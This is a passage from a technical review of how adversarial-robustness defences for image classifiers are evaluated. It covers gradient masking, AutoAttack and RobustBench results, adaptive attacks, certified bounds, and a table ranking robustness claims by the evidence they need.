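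A defence can show no signs of masked gradients and still be weak. Mustafa and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network with white-box attacks and found 32.6% accuracy under I-FGSM, 33.2% under MI-FGSM and 27.2% under PGD. Iterative attacks beat FGSM, white-box attacks beat transferred ones, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. Attacking the loss used for training made almost no difference. These are the results expected of a network without masked gradients.

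AutoAttack then reduced the accuracy of a version of this defence from a reported 32.32% to 0.28%. Square alone would not have exposed the weakness, since it left 33.91% correct. APGD with ordinary cross-entropy cut accuracy to 8.16%, which suggests that the original gradient attacks were too short. Each had taken ten steps of a tenth of the budget. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks at ε = 8 may need hundreds of steps of size 1 before they stop improving. They suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and PGD agreed closely, but similar attacks with the same settings would do so whether or not they were strong enough.

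*Auto-ART* (2026) reports that one automated check for gradient masking detected it in 11 of 12 configurations known to have it. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

A more direct approach is to test the attack on a network that certainly has adversarial examples. The evaluator keeps most of the defended network but retrains its last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. An attack that can't find that example is too weak to support any claim about the original network. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, applied this test to a defence that combines predictions from many noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. The attack from the defence's original evaluation passed the test only 60% of the time.

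### Adaptive attacks

Researchers developed the standard attacks and chose their default settings using the networks and defences that existed at the time. Carlini and colleagues argue that there is therefore little reason to expect these attacks to work well against a new defence. An adaptive attacker studies how the defence works and why existing attacks might fail on it, then changes them accordingly. The attacker may know everything except a small secret, such as a random number drawn for each image. Carlini and colleagues accept such a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by sending queries.

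By 2020 most papers on defences included some adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all had already been tested against adaptive attacks, but the new attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of a baseline model. No single attack would have worked against all thirteen, but the successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. They used something close to ordinary gradient steps, with a loss function chosen to suit the defence.

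k-Winners-Take-All was one of the thirteen. Because its output jumps so often, the gradient at one point reveals little about the surrounding region. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small random changes to the image. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version of the defence from 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack had left a different version at 18.5%, which most readers would have taken for partial robustness.

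They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, so the result doesn't mean that every published defence fails. They also don't claim that the underlying techniques are worthless. They conclude that an adaptive attack can't be automated, which limits what any fixed collection of attacks can establish.

Zhang and colleagues' study shows how large the gap can still be. AutoAttack left their CIFAR-10 version of the defence correct on 61.8% of 100 test images. They then made the attack stronger step by step:

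| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 |
| The same, computed on a version that takes a simple mean of the predictions | 32.6 |
| The same, averaging gradients over the defence's randomness | 27.5 |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 |

Replacing the defence's unusual rule for combining its predictions improved the attack most. The rule had masked the gradients, and adversarial examples computed without it transferred to the full defence.

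Adaptive evaluations can also contain mistakes. An earlier version of this study had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget, which made the defence look weaker than it was. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the error. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished adversarial examples and checking them with a separate program.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench in 2025 and 2026

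AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes it as widely accepted. *VanillaBench* counts 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard at ε = 8, all published between 2018 and 2024. Their average accuracy under AutoAttack is 53.4%.

In April 2026, the top network on RobustBench had 93.7% accuracy without an attack and 73.7% under AutoAttack. The second-place network scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.3%, but RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any accepted evaluation has found. An attack that approximated the gradient of an added component had reduced the second-place network's accuracy to 73.1%. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack score and so calls the second-place network the most robust.

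The two figures match or nearly match for most entries, which suggests that AutoAttack works well on ordinary adversarially trained networks. It is less reliable for networks with unusual components. One entry scored 71.3% under AutoAttack but 64.2% once the evaluators added examples transferred from the adversarially trained network it was based on.

RobustBench's maintainers avoid some of these problems by generally excluding defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each image, because such features often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. A randomised purifier such as DiffPure is therefore normally ineligible for the benchmark.

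Some researchers also run a reduced version of AutoAttack to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, uses a quarter of the test images and takes 40 steps instead of 100. The resulting accuracies are about half a point higher than on the leaderboard, which could change the order of two defences with close scores but matters little when the difference is large.

### What a certificate adds

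However carefully people choose the attacks, they can test only finitely many, and someone may later find a better one. More testing cannot rule this out, but a certificate can, because it proves that no allowed change to the input alters the label.

To see how such a proof works, take a classifier that chooses label A over label B whenever the weighted sum $w^\top x + b$ is positive. Within the budget, the lowest value an attacker can reach is

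$$w^\top x + b - \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1 .$$

With a sum of 0.8, absolute weights that add up to 3 and an ε of 0.1, the lowest value is 0.8 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, so label A is safe against every attack. For a deep network, a program can calculate similar limits one layer at a time. It usually has to assume that the worst cases for different units occur together, even when no single image could cause them all. The limits are then looser than necessary, so a failure to certify an image doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists.

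The share of images that the program certifies as correct and the accuracy under attack together bracket the robust accuracy:

$$A_{\text{certified}} \;\le\; A(\varepsilon) \;\le\; A_{\text{attacked}} .$$

For some networks, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are close enough to leave little doubt about the true robust accuracy. The most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's study had a certified accuracy of 93.32% when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 of the pixel range, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. Its robust accuracy on the tested images must lie between these figures. No attack within that limit, including MI-FGSM, DI-FGSM and any future attack, can reduce it below 93.32%.

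Certifying robustness is much harder on photographs. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 32.24% at ε = 8 and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But the network classifies only 44.7% of images correctly without an attack, less than half as many as the top network on the leaderboard. The top network is probably far more robust at the same budget, but nobody has proved it. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that the best methods could certify only a small amount of robustness on ImageNet.

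A certificate applies only to particular images, one kind of limit on changes to them, and one size of that limit. An operator can run the same program on a new image, but this proves only that the label won't change within that limit, not that it is correct.

A claim of proven robustness needs a certificate, which guarantees a lower bound on the change an attacker needs to fool a network. CLEVER only estimates the size of that change, so it can't support such a claim. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) points out that CLEVER relies on gradients and that its estimate can therefore be too high when a defence masks them, just as a failed attack can make a network seem more robust than it is.

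### Claims in order of strength

A paper's claims about a defence can range from a report of one experiment to a statement about every possible attack. The table starts with the weakest claim, and each claim after it needs more evidence.

| Claim about the network | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It resists this attack at these settings | One test, with the budget, surrogate, number of steps, images counted and ordinary errors all stated |
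| It resists this attack | The highest success rate over many settings and surrogates, including defended ones |
| It resists known transfer attacks within this budget | Different attacks from dissimilar surrogates, counted image by image |
| It resists known attacks within this budget | White-box attacks run until they stop improving, attacks without gradients, and no warning signs of masking |
| It resists attackers who know how it works | Adaptive attacks, preferably by outsiders, that also succeed on a deliberately vulnerable version |
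| It is robust within this budget | A certificate for each image counted |

All the claims except the last rest on a search that found nothing, so a better search can overturn them. There may also be evidence for one claim about a defence even when the next has been clearly refuted. PubDef, for instance, resists a long list of transfer attacks but not white-box PGD. Akrout's MNIST results support only the weakest claim in the table, since adversarial examples from an ordinary network fooled the one trained with feedback alignment.
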